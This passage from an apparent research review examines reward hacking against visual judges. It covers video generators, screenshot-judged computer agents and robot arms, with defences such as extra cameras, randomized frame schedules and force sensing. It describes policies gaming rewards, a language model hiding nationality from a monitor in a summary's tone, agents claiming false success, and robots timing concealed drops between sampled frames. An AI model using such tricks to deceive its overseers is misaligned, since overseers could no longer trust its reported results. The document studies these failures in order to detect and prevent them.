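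Video generators can also lose motion as their reward rises. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator optimized against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell slightly. Halfway through, the reward model gave the generated videos a score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for real ones. This run included a second training objective that kept the generator close to ordinary videos. Without it, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

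In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to make videos of a ball finding its way through a maze. With VLM judges as the reward, it learned to make convincing videos that didn't solve the maze. The researchers established this independently of the judges, using a program that tracked the ball and compared its path with the correct one. Of the image and video cases, this one is closest to a robot's situation, because the judge had to follow an object through a sequence of events. But it isn't sleight of hand, because the wrong path was in full view.

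Training on a VLM's judgement doesn't always teach a model to fool the VLM. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026), language models wrote programs that produced short animations, and three VLMs voted on 4 to 12 questions about each one. For the smaller model, people agreed with the VLMs' judgements 88.2% of the time before reinforcement learning and 88.7% afterwards. If the model had learned to fool the VLMs, agreement should have fallen. The figure doesn't show whether the VLMs were too lenient or too strict in the remaining cases, but it is reasonable evidence that their answers to several specific questions can stay reliable through a moderate amount of training.

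### Three kinds of multimodal reward hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compares rewards in controlled experiments. The policy is itself a VLM, which receives a picture and a question and writes an answer. In the main experiments, the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Most of the rewards are simple rules that check the answer's text without examining the picture.

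Yao and colleagues sort the failures into three overlapping categories. In decision hacking, the model makes the choice the reward favours regardless of what the picture shows, typically by refusing harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects as if it had seen them to collect a bonus for visual evidence. In reward-form hacking, it gives nearly the same formulaic answer to everything.

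The reported rates are broken down by reward and model size, not by category. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified each answer as hacking or not. The table shows these results for questions that weren't deliberately ambiguous, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| What the reward checked | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only, in a way that favoured refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
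| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer against a reference helped at every size. Adding a check for visual evidence made hacking slightly more common, because a model could pass it by naming suitable objects. On chart questions, where a VLM rather than a keyword list checked the evidence, adding the check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more reliable check, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

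They also measured how often an answer was a hack when its reward had gone up during training:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hack} \,\big|\, r_{\text{after}} > r_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) was higher than the overall hacking rate in several settings, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from bad answers. NRFR can include questions where the earlier answer was already a hack, so it is weaker evidence of newly created failures than its name suggests.

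In an extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other answer lost 1. The share of hacked answers ranged from 45.5% to about 68%, depending on the training algorithm and model size. A model that picked words at random would almost never make the long sequence of choices needed to produce the exact phrase. A language model can find the phrase because it already tends to refuse in stock phrases.

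### Agents whose judge reads screenshots

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, and a VLM often judges from screenshots whether they succeeded. This setting seems ideal for visual tricks, because an agent could leave a convincing window open without doing the work. So far, research has documented the weaknesses of these VLM judges much better than any trick an agent has learned.

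Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 VLM judges on 1,019 recorded attempts that people had labelled. The best judge was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 69.7% on a set of hard cases, where always answering "failure" would have scored about the same. In two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task.

Changing which of the last few screenshots the judges received moved average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. An agent may therefore persuade the judge by announcing success at the end, without changing anything on the screen. However, the recordings came from existing agents, none of which had trained against the judges.

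Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained an agent on the verdict of a vision-language model. The judge received only the instruction and the final screenshot, so the agent's claims couldn't influence it. True success still rose in the best version, from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOS tasks, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows tasks and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux tasks.

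That version corrected the reward for the judge's known error rates. If $e_-$ is the share of failures that the judge accepts, $e_+$ the share of successes that it rejects and $\tilde r$ its verdict (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

On average over all attempts, the formula gives the right reward, and it raised success by about 5 points more than the raw verdicts did. But for any one operating system, it shifts and stretches every verdict in the same way, so a final screen that reliably fools the judge keeps its full advantage over an honest failure. The method also assumes that the error rates stay the same while the agent learns, but an exploit would change them.

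Other systems show the judge more screenshots, or let the agent choose which ones the judge sees. The agent in *ZeroGUI* (2025) earns reward only if a VLM that receives every screenshot gives the same favourable verdict several times. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SmartSnap, in which agents learn to complete the task and to pick the snapshots that prove it. This reduces the amount the judge has to review, but it also rewards skill in presenting evidence. An agent could leave out the snapshot in which something went wrong, although the survey reports no such case.

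Robotics provides a clearer case of a policy receiving undeserved reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot had to assemble a nut, and a VLM judged from the images so far whether it had finished. The reward rose during training, but according to the environment's own record, the robot never succeeded. The VLM marked the task complete before the nut was in place, so this looks more like a grading error than concealment.

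### A blocked camera and a coded summary

Wang and colleagues expect more capable policies to move from exaggerating surface features to manipulating judges, and eventually to interfering with tests, tools and cameras. The best evidence for the last stage comes from small artificial environments built to allow it. Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera watching the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which the camera would end the episode.

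The agent can instead push a box into the camera's line of sight. The camera then misses the first box that enters the hole, the episode continues and the agent can push in the other one. If the intended solution takes $n$ moves and the blocked-camera solution takes $m$, their returns are

$$1 - 0.01n \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - 0.01m$$

so blocking the camera pays whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. Neither half of the plan works without the other, because blocking the camera earns nothing by itself and a second box can't score if the camera has seen the first.

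Farquhar and colleagues found that agents with a short planning horizon didn't block the camera, while agents that planned far enough ahead did. The main results come from value iteration, which calculates the best action in every possible state, so they show an incentive to block the camera but not that an agent would discover the plan by trial and error. A program rewarded the agent for boxes that really entered the hole, and the camera only determined when the episode ended.

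Their loan experiment involves text, but it is the documented case most similar in structure to sleight of hand. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in that version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

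Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, the model described the same income and expenses more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize, yet the decisions were better than the finances alone could explain. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, and the model's score dropped sharply.

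The model learned this in stages. It first found a version that needed little coordination between summary and decision, and later a better one in which the two steps depended on each other. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still encoded it rather than stating it openly. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the concealment may come more from its existing habits than from pressure from the monitor.

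### How rare a behaviour can be

The reweighting rule gives a rough idea of how far such training can search. Suppose a trick occurs in a fraction $p$ of the initial policy's attempts and scores higher than everything else by an amount $a$. After idealized training, its share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{a/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{a/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ again sets the penalty for departing from the initial policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the factor $e^{a/\beta}$ is $e^5$, or about 148. The table compares four starting frequencies and adds how often the trick would appear by chance in 5,040 attempts, the length of one of Luo and colleagues' drawer-opening runs.

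| Initial frequency | Expected appearances in 5,040 attempts | Share after idealized training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005 | 0.015% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000005 | 0.000015% |

Weakening the penalty changes the last column but not the middle one. With $\beta$ at about 0.024, even the one-in-a-billion trick would make up half of all attempts under the formula. But a real run would almost certainly never produce the trick, and an algorithm that learns from its own attempts can't reward a trick that never appears in them.

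The number of steps matters mainly because each additional step makes the whole trick less likely to occur by chance. If an arm has a 1 in 10 chance of making each necessary movement at the right moment, a three-step trick occurs once in 1,000 attempts and a nine-step trick once in a billion. In 5,040 attempts, the arm would probably find the three-step trick and might find a four-step one. A million attempts would extend this to only about six steps. But if the initial policy already makes each movement half the time, a twelve-step trick occurs about once in 4,096 attempts. A policy that starts out able to grasp, carry and release objects can therefore discover much longer tricks than one that starts with random movements.

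### Partial reward for intermediate steps

Reward for intermediate steps can greatly improve the odds that a policy discovers a trick. If a trick has three steps, and the policy performs each at the right moment once in 1,000 attempts, the whole trick occurs once in a billion attempts. Training that rewards only the finished trick therefore gives the policy nothing to learn from.

Now suppose the judge raises the score by 0.5 as soon as the policy takes the first step. The policy will take that step about five times in 5,040 attempts, and training can raise its frequency from 0.1% to 13%. If training then continues from the new policy instead of holding it close to the old one, another round of the same strength raises the frequency to 96%. The second step now occurs in about one attempt in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and the process can repeat. Finding the whole trick takes three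 searches for a one-in-1,000 event, which requires thousands of attempts rather than a billion.

The reweighting formula doesn't capture this effect because it depends only on the total score of a complete attempt, regardless of how the judge divides it among the steps. Partial reward helps because real training keeps drawing new attempts from the changed policy.

Engineers use partial reward deliberately to teach difficult skills. Liu and colleagues found that rewarding their video generator only for solving the whole maze wasn't enough. They added a reward for the share of steps it got right before its first mistake:

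$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{j} \mathbb{1}[\text{step } k \text{ is correct}]$$

A path that goes wrong at the fifth of ten steps earns 0.4 under this formula instead of zero. Together with rewards for perfect solutions and for keeping the maze's layout stable, this partial reward helped raise perfect solutions from 65% to 94% on three-dimensional mazes and from 39% to 90% on mazes with traps, although they fell from 57% to 48% on irregular ones. Liu and colleagues could trust the partial reward because a tracker checked each step. A visual reward model that estimates progress frame by frame offers the same kind of guidance, but it may also reward the steps of a trick.

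Whether partial reward leads to a trick depends on the intermediate steps. The loan model could start with a simple hack that already earned reward and then improve it. Partial reward is less likely to lead to the drop behind the box, because that trick begins the same way as the honest task, with the gripper closing on the cube and starting to lift. If the judge rewards those steps, the arm will usually learn to lift the cube properly, and dropping it then gains nothing. The trick has an advantage only if the last part of the honest task is unreliable, for instance because the cube often slips.

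Skills can also transfer between tasks. Black and colleagues note that their generator initially never succeeded at some prompts, including the dolphin on a bicycle, and that it improved on them only because training on other prompts carried over. Under the reweighting rule, its success rate on those prompts would have stayed at zero. In the same way, a robot might learn to release objects behind a screen in one task and to lift a closed gripper in another, then combine the two in a third task where it had never done either. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

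### Designing deception with a model of the observer

A system that can predict an observer's reactions doesn't have to find tricks by chance. In *Magic in the machine* (2014), Williams and McOwan used a computer to design two magic tricks, a jigsaw and a mind-reading card trick. The jigsaw relies on an old geometric principle. When someone reassembles it differently, some of the shapes on it disappear because the remaining shapes have absorbed their area. The designer has to balance the size of the puzzle, the number of pieces and the number of shapes that vanish against the risk that spectators notice the remaining shapes have grown.

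Williams and McOwan combined the mathematics of the trick with experimental data on what people perceive, and had a computer search for the best balance. They tested the results on audiences and sold the tricks through a magic shop in London. People chose the method, including the principle of the vanishing shapes, and the program optimized within it. But the program did this before anyone had watched a performance, which a policy that learns only from scored attempts can't do.

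Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa applied a similar idea to movement in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and a longer article in 2015. Their robot reaches for one of two objects while a person tries to guess which. The model of the observer assumes that people expect efficient movement. If the hand has travelled from its starting point $S$ to a point $Q$ along a path $\xi$, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal $G$ is

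$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(G)\,\frac{e^{-C(\xi) - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

where $P(G)$ is the observer's initial expectation, $C(\xi)$ is the cost of the path so far and $V_G$ is the cost of the cheapest route to the goal from a given point. For example, suppose both objects are equally likely and equally far away at the start. If the hand then reaches a point with a remaining cost of 6.2 to the decoy and 7.2 to the real target, the model gives the decoy a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

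To deceive the observer, the robot plans a path that makes the decoy seem the likely target for as long as possible, then turns to the real one. People who watched such paths were more likely to guess the target wrong than people who watched efficient ones. This is misdirection over time, which the planner generates automatically for a particular observer. However, the researchers wrote deception into the objective and supplied the observer model. The work therefore shows what a planner can do with such a model, but doesn't show that a policy would acquire one through reward training.

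A robot that plans with predicted video could use a visual reward model, or a good imitation of one, as its observer model. A search of this kind produced the picture of the clock and needed no previous example of the cheat.

### Policies that already know about magic

Language models change the starting probabilities. They have read descriptions of the French drop and palming, and they can now control robots.

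A policy built on a language model can plan before it moves. A conventional policy would need a long series of lucky movements to hide a cube behind a box while appearing to lift it. A language model could describe the trick in one sentence of a plan, then carry it out with movements it already performs fairly reliably. To use invented numbers, if the model proposed such a plan once in 1,000 attempts and carried it out half the time, the trick would occur once in 2,000 attempts, often enough for a run like Luo and colleagues' to discover it easily. Nobody appears to have measured how often a robot controlled by a language model attempts a physical deception.

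The starting probability could also be extremely low, because developers train these models to follow instructions and be honest. The loan experiment suggests that a model's existing habits can raise or lower this probability. A model that can write also has easier options than sleight of hand. If the judge reads the robot's own account of what it did, as the judges did in Sun and colleagues' tests, a false report takes one step and no dexterity. Training would probably discover false reports long before it discovered a hidden drop.

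## Which visual deceptions to expect

Many visual reward models receive only images and an instruction, so a policy trained on one can't raise its score with a false report. It can do so only by changing what the camera records. The following predictions are inferred from the experiments on people, machine judges and trained policies, and no study has tested them as a set.

### What the percentages mean

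Each prediction assumes the same kind of experiment. An engineer trains a robot arm policy for a few thousand attempts, using the score from one fixed judge with one fixed camera as the reward. The engineer also trains a second policy, the control, from the same starting point but rewards it for true success. The task meets the conditions that favour the predicted behaviour. The prediction is correct if that behaviour ends up clearly more common in the judge-trained policy than in the control. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely that is.

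| Behaviour | Limit it uses | Measurement that would reveal it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right action on the wrong object | The score depends more on the action than on its target | Movement of every object the instruction doesn't name | Likely, 90% |
| Alignment along the line of sight | One camera can't resolve depth | Direction of the errors in final position | Likely, 80% |
| A goal-like pose held only when scored | The score depends on one moment | A recording that continues after scoring | Likely, 75% |
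| A gripper that hides whether it made contact | Fingers are opaque | Contact data, compared with what the camera could show | Likely, 70% |
| An irregularity outside what the judge was asked to check | A narrow instruction | The same movement record, plus an open question to the judge | Possible, 40% |
| A decisive event between sampled frames | The judge has no image of the event | Event times compared with frame times | Possible, 25% |
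| Exchange of identical objects during occlusion | Nothing visible tells the objects apart | Simulator identities, or marks the camera can't show | Possible, 15% |
| Gaze cues and other social misdirection | People's attention to other people | Ratings with the robot's head covered | Unlikely against machine judges, under 2%; possible against human raters, 10% |

Every behaviour in the likely group can fool a reward model that sees only a single image at the end of the attempt, so none of them is sleight of hand. The closest to sleight of hand are the event between frames and the exchange of identical objects. The cube that drops behind a box belongs near the exchange, at a likelihood of roughly 10 to 15%, because it also needs several movements in the right order and an obstacle in the right place.

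### Behaviours that look right at one moment

Acting on the wrong object is the safest prediction, because Luo and colleagues have already measured it in simulation and on a physical arm. It involves no concealment, and it is likely when the initial policy already makes the mistake fairly often and the judge scores it above the attempts it would replace. The share of attempts that fail this way understates the change, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the wrong, upper drawer by more than 20 mm, the increase after training on Robometer was 15.7 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for failures alone.

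Alignment along the line of sight is likely when the judge has one camera and success depends on depth, as in reaching for a point in mid-air. A shadow or a visible point of contact would make it less likely. To measure it, let $\mathbf{e}_i$ be the vector from the target to the gripper at the end of attempt $i$, and let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the camera to the target. The share of the squared error that lies along the line of sight is

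$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert^2}$$

If errors are equally large in all three directions, $\rho$ is about 1/3. If the gripper typically misses by 6 cm in depth and by 1 cm in each of the other two directions, $\rho$ is 36/38, or about 0.95. Some arms are less accurate in one direction, so the engineer should compare $\rho$ with its value for the control policy. Moving the camera and training again would be a stronger check. If the errors come from the judge's view, their main direction should turn with the camera.

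A pose that looks like success works best when the judge scores only one moment. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* queried the VLM once per attempt to save computation, and gave the reward at the end. A robot arm meant to put a can in a bin could then get the reward by holding the can over the bin as the attempt ends. General-purpose VLMs are especially prone to this error, since they often classify attempts as successful while the robot is still picking up the object.

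A policy may need to hold a successful-looking pose for only one step, because Robometer's published training recipe stops an attempt as soon as the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that, on a set of drawer attempts, this rule stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

A stricter reward model would reduce the reward for deception without removing it. Schroeder and colleagues report that when SOLE-R1 wrongly treated closeness or alignment as progress, it usually gave a moderate score and rarely marked the task complete. A moderate score can still reinforce a pose if most other attempts score near zero. An engineer can detect this behaviour by opening and withdrawing the gripper after the last scored frame and recording for a few more seconds. A can that was only hovering over the bin will then fall or move away with the arm.

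A gripper may hide whether it made contact with an object, as the simulated hand did in 2017. Dharna and colleagues point out that the hand could look successful without learning the fine motor skills that grasping requires, so this behaviour is most likely when the grasp is difficult. It is also more likely when the fingers cover the object during a real grasp, because a judge that marked down every covered object would then penalize real successes. It is less likely if the robot has to lift the object afterwards, since an object it hadn't grasped would stay on the table in view.

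Current judges often have no good way to score an attempt when the camera can't show the contact. The outcome judge in *FLORA* (2026), a suite of open models for robotics, scores attempts from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). Its prompt includes the instruction to "judge only what is visible in the trajectory", which doesn't settle how to score an attempt when the fingers cover the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues saw general-purpose judges treat a covered object as a lifted one.

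Force sensors in the fingers, or the simulator's contact record, would reveal the behaviour. If training has produced it, attempts where the fingertips face away from the camera should have become more common during training, and real contact should be much rarer in them than in attempts where the fingertips are visible. Confidence is slightly lower here because the clearest case involved human raters, and OpenAI published few details about it.

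### Side effects and exchanged objects

A judge that checks only the named task may give a full score to an attempt that breaks something else. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a video generator on mazes with a reward for keeping the layout stable. Without that reward, the generator could score well by removing walls in later frames. Similarly, a robot might knock a cup off the table because the cup stood between the gripper and the cube.

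Shin found in medical tests that narrow instructions make models less likely to report problems the instructions don't mention, even when the models can detect them. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous, so a judge may be more likely to report a smashed cup than a scratched table.

The confidence is only 40% because an unreported side effect earns no reward by itself. Training will favour it only if it makes the named task easier or quicker, and the control policy may learn the same shortcut if its reward also doesn't depend on the cup. The behaviour would then be common in both policies, so the prediction would fail even though the cup still gets broken. An open question about the same video, such as "What else changed on the table?", would show whether the judge could have reported the damage.

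Swapping identical objects matters only when the instruction depends on an object's history. If the task is to lift a red cube, either of two identical red cubes will do. But if the task is to return the cube that came from the left-hand tray, a robot could let both cubes pass behind a box and bring out whichever is easier to reach.

Judges seem to track identical objects better when they reason before answering. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, GPT-6 Sol was right on 30% of cup videos with five swaps when it answered immediately and 84% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score about 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 96% with reasoning but fell to 34% when the number of swaps rose to 16. A reward model that outputs a score immediately is probably closer to a model answering without reasoning, unless it was trained specifically to track objects.

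A model that can follow shell games may still lose track of objects during ordinary occlusion. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, GPT-6.1 answered 92.5% of questions about real cup games correctly, but only 52.5% on a broader test that included how often objects disappeared and when they came back, where guessing would score about 30%. Even a perfect observer can't follow a completely hidden exchange, so whether this deception appears depends mostly on whether the policy discovers it. The robot has to bring two matching objects behind the same obstacle, and few tasks reward the first steps toward doing that.

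### When an event falls between frames

Suppose a judge receives eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second attempt, including the first and the last. Eight frames leave seven gaps, so the frames are 10/7, or about 1.43, seconds apart. If an event lasts for $d$ seconds, the gap between frames is $g$ seconds, and $d$ is smaller than $g$, the judge misses the event when it starts late enough to avoid one frame and finishes before the next. For an event that may start at any moment with equal probability, the chance of this is

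$$P(\text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{d}{g} = 1 - \frac{0.5}{1.43} \approx 0.65$$

for an event of half a second. With 16 frames, the chance falls to 25%, and with 21 it is zero. The judge in *FLORA* takes up to ten frames per second but never more than 64 in total. In a ten-second attempt, it can't miss a half-second event entirely. In a one-minute attempt, its frames are 0.95 seconds apart and it would miss the event about 48% of the time.

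A judge that misses an event may still see its result in later frames. A cube that falls onto an open table will still be lying there 1.43 seconds later. The gap between frames helps the robot fool the judge only if the event leaves no visible trace. That could happen if an obstacle hides the result, or if the instruction restricts how the robot does the task. For example, a robot told to carry an egg to a bowl without letting go could drop the egg a short way onto a cloth and pick it up again.

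For the robot to learn this trick, dropping the egg must also earn more reward than trying to carry it properly. If the judge gives 0 when it sees the drop and 1 when it doesn't, an arm that always drops the egg earns 0.65 on average. An arm that can carry the egg properly in more than 65% of attempts would earn more by doing that. A trick with three such events at unrelated times would go completely unseen in only about 27% of attempts, since $0.65^3 \approx 0.27$.

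If the timing of the drop is unrelated to the timing of the frames, practice can raise the 65% only by making the drop shorter. A drop lasting a fifth of a second would fall between frames 86% of the time. To do better without shortening the drop, the policy needs to let go at moments that tend to fall between frames. It can do this only if the frames follow a regular schedule and its observations indicate where in that schedule it is.

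In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, every attempt lasted 300 steps, and the judge always received the images from steps 0, 43, 85, 128, 171, 214, 256 and 299. Their policy had no clock, because it chose its movements from current observations, but an arm's position can roughly indicate the time. Suppose an arm passes the edge of a box at about step 106 in nearly every attempt. If it opens its fingers there, the drop happens between the frames at steps 85 and 128. The policy can learn this without representing the schedule, because attempts in which the fingers happen to open near the edge of the box score higher, and training makes that movement more frequent.

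The arm's timing would have to be fairly precise. In the ten-second example, if the arm aims its half-second drop at the middle of a gap and its timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of a second, about 94% of drops fall entirely between frames. With a standard deviation of half a second, that falls to about 70%, which is hardly better than chance. If attempts vary in length, evenly spaced frames also fall at different times in each attempt, which makes them harder to predict from the arm's position.

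A reward at every step doesn't necessarily close the gaps between the judge's queries. Schroeder and colleagues could query their judge less often than the robot moved and fill in the missing rewards by linear interpolation. If the judge gives 0.4 at one query and 0.6 at the next, the robot receives 0.5 at the halfway point, even if it dropped the egg at that moment.

The confidence is 25% because this behaviour requires three conditions that are each common but rarely occur together: the drop must leave no trace, honest success must be difficult, and the arm must move in much the same way each time. But unlike the drop behind a box, this behaviour can improve gradually, since each small shift away from a frame raises the average score.

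### Gaze and other social cues

Social misdirection has the weakest support. A magician's gaze added little even with human audiences, and GPT-5.2 often couldn't tell who was watching whom.

Most robot arms also have no head or eyes to gaze with. The prediction for human raters therefore applies mainly to humanoid robots whose heads turn during the task, in clips long enough for the movement to affect the viewer. The one- or two-second clips in the 2017 experiment leave little time for that. To measure the effect, the engineer could cover the robot's head in half of the clips, much as Thomas and Didierjean did with their magician, and compare the ratings. If the cue fooled raters, a reward model trained on their choices might reward it too, which is the main way it could affect a machine judge.

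A mimed handover is a stronger candidate than a glance. Machine judges, like people, tend to assume that expected actions took place, so a gripper that closes on nothing and moves away as if carrying an object might mislead both. This would be a form of hidden contact, and it wouldn't require the observer to follow a gaze.

### A test for sleight of hand

A high score for a failed attempt doesn't by itself show whether the robot concealed something or the judge misread clear images. An experiment could separate these explanations by finishing training and then changing only what the judge receives. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a robot policy.

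The engineer stops all learning and records a few hundred attempts at the full frame rate, from the original camera and from a second one. The judge scores each attempt on its usual frames, then scores the same recordings with one thing changed. In one version, the first and last frames stay the same and the six between them shift in time by various fractions of the gap between frames. In another, the frames show the same moments from the second camera. A third keeps the original camera and gives the judge only the final frame.

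The robot's movements are identical in every version, so any change in score comes from the evidence. This requires the judge's camera to be separate from the policy's, as it was in Luo and colleagues' experiments. It also helps if the judge is consistent. Robometer gave exactly the same scores when they rescored 32 stored attempts on a second installation of their software.

An unfamiliar camera angle may lower every score, including those of real successes. The engineer can correct for this by subtracting the change among successes from the change among failures. If $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_S$ are the average scores of failures and successes on the usual frames, and $\bar{s}'_F$ and $\bar{s}'_S$ are the averages after the change, the effect is

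$$\Delta = (\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}'_F) - (\bar{s}_S - \bar{s}'_S)$$

For example, if failures fall from 0.70 to 0.25 and successes from 0.80 to 0.75, $\Delta$ is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The different kinds of failure should then produce different patterns:

| High-scoring failure | Middle frames moved | Second camera | Final frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgraded failure, such as the wrong drawer | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
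| Viewpoint exploit, such as the hovering gripper | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Event between frames, such as the dropped egg | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Drop behind a box while the arm blocks the view | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

The last column separates the hover from the hidden drop, because only the drop relies on an earlier frame that shows the grasp.

If the score falls when the middle frames are moved, the gaps between frames hid the event. The timing could still be accidental, since 65% of half-second events fall between frames anyway. The engineer should therefore check when the drops happen in all attempts that contain one. Using only the high-scoring attempts would bias the result, because those are the ones in which the judge missed the drop. If 90 of 100 drops fall between frames, the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since chance would give about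 65, with a standard deviation of about 5.

Even then, the arm might drop the egg at that point for a mechanical reason, such as a sharp turn in its path. To rule this out, the engineer can resume training on several copies of the policy, each with a different frame schedule. If the drops move into the new gaps, the behaviour depends on the judge's frames. If they stay where they were and the reward falls, the original timing was probably luck.

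## Changing what the judge sees and how reward is paid

An engineer could also use the second camera and the shifted frames from that test during training, so that a trick earns less reward from the start. These defences change what the judge sees but not the judge itself. Others change which scores count as reward, or when the policy receives them.

### A second camera

Suppose a gripper stops 10 cm behind its target, exactly on the line from the camera through the target, so that the two coincide in the image. Now add a distant second camera whose line of sight meets the first at an angle $\theta$. From there, the gripper appears to the side of the target by

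$$10\text{ cm} \times \sin\theta$$

which is 8.7 cm at 60 degrees. At 10 degrees it is only 1.7 cm, and at 180 degrees it is zero, because a camera on the opposite side looks along the same line.

The angle between the cameras therefore determines how large a miss can go unnoticed. If the judge overlooks sideways misses of less than 2 cm, it can still miss a depth error of up to $2/\sin\theta$ cm with the second camera, which is 2.3 cm at 60 degrees and 11.5 cm at 10 degrees. A well-placed second camera should nearly eliminate tricks that rely on alignment along the line of sight, as it did for the Stanford students' simulated arm. It also works against a gripper that hides whether it made contact, if the camera can see between the fingers and the object.

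*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the drawer experiments, compared using one camera with using four to train simulated humanoids. The humanoids earned reward partly for how well videos of their movements matched a written description. The table shows average returns over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | 0° camera | 90° camera | 180° camera | 270° camera | All four |
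|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Running | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Sliding | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sitting down, hard version | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

*MVR* reports that four cameras added 96 to 98 points over the 90° camera on the last three tasks, but on running, the 180° camera alone did better than all four together. The sitting results fit the geometry best, because the two side cameras show the distance between the robot and the chair, and both did better than the other two. The four-camera results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 57 to 143 points on those three tasks. Because the robots also earned the ordinary task reward, the experiment tests whether extra cameras give better guidance, not whether they stop a policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

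*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on 180 recordings of physical robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt or clearing a desk. The judge had to tell successes from partial successes and failures. It judged 151 recordings correctly with one camera view and 167 with several, a difference the researchers attribute to moments when a hand covers the object. They made this comparison only on finished recordings, so no policy had a chance to find the judge's remaining mistakes.

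The engineer must also decide how to combine the scores. *RMTL* (2026) scores six fixed views separately and averages the results, and in one example the scores for the same moment differ substantially. Suppose a hover scores 0.9 from one camera and 0.1 from the other five, while a real grasp scores 0.9 from four cameras and 0.1 from the two whose view the fingers block. Averaging gives the hover 0.23 and the grasp 0.63. If the engineer uses only the lowest score, both get 0.1, so the policy gets no extra reward for actually grasping the object.

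The drawback of averaging is that each additional camera the hover fools adds 0.13 to its score, so training can move gradually towards a pose that fools most of them. If the cube falls into an opaque cup, only a camera above could see it, so adding more cameras around the table doesn't help.

In simulation, extra views can add almost no rendering work. *MVR* rendered each scored attempt from one of four cameras, chosen at random, so it rendered no more video than a single-camera system would. The average reward is the same as if all four scores were averaged, because the policy can't know which camera will count. On a physical robot, each extra view requires another camera, which somebody has to mount and keep in place.

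### Depth, touch and force

A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, so it would detect the 10 cm gap without a second viewpoint. But it can't measure anything behind that surface, so a forearm or a box hides a cube from it just as it does from an ordinary camera.

Touch and force readings can supply information that the fingers hide from the cameras. Fingers closing on a 4 cm cube stop 4 cm apart instead of meeting. A force sensor in the wrist would also measure the cube's weight, about 1 newton for 100 grams. If the cube dropped behind a box, that reading would change at once, whatever the cameras showed. Existing robots already provide some of this information. For example, the policies of Schroeder and colleagues received joint readings, but their judge did not.

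To use such readings, the engineer has to write a rule, such as counting the visual score only while the fingers are 3 to 5 cm apart and the wrist carries about 1 newton. Rules like this bring back the task-specific work that visual judges were supposed to replace. A policy could also satisfy the rule without doing the task. The weight check excludes an arm that holds its fingers 4 cm apart in empty air, but an arm that lifts the wrong block of the same size and weight passes both checks.

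### Frame times, object tracks and open questions

Shifting the whole frame schedule by a random amount in each attempt keeps a policy from timing its drops to happen between frames. With eight frames in ten seconds, a well-timed arm can hide about 94% of half-second drops when the schedule is fixed, but only about 65% when it shifts randomly.

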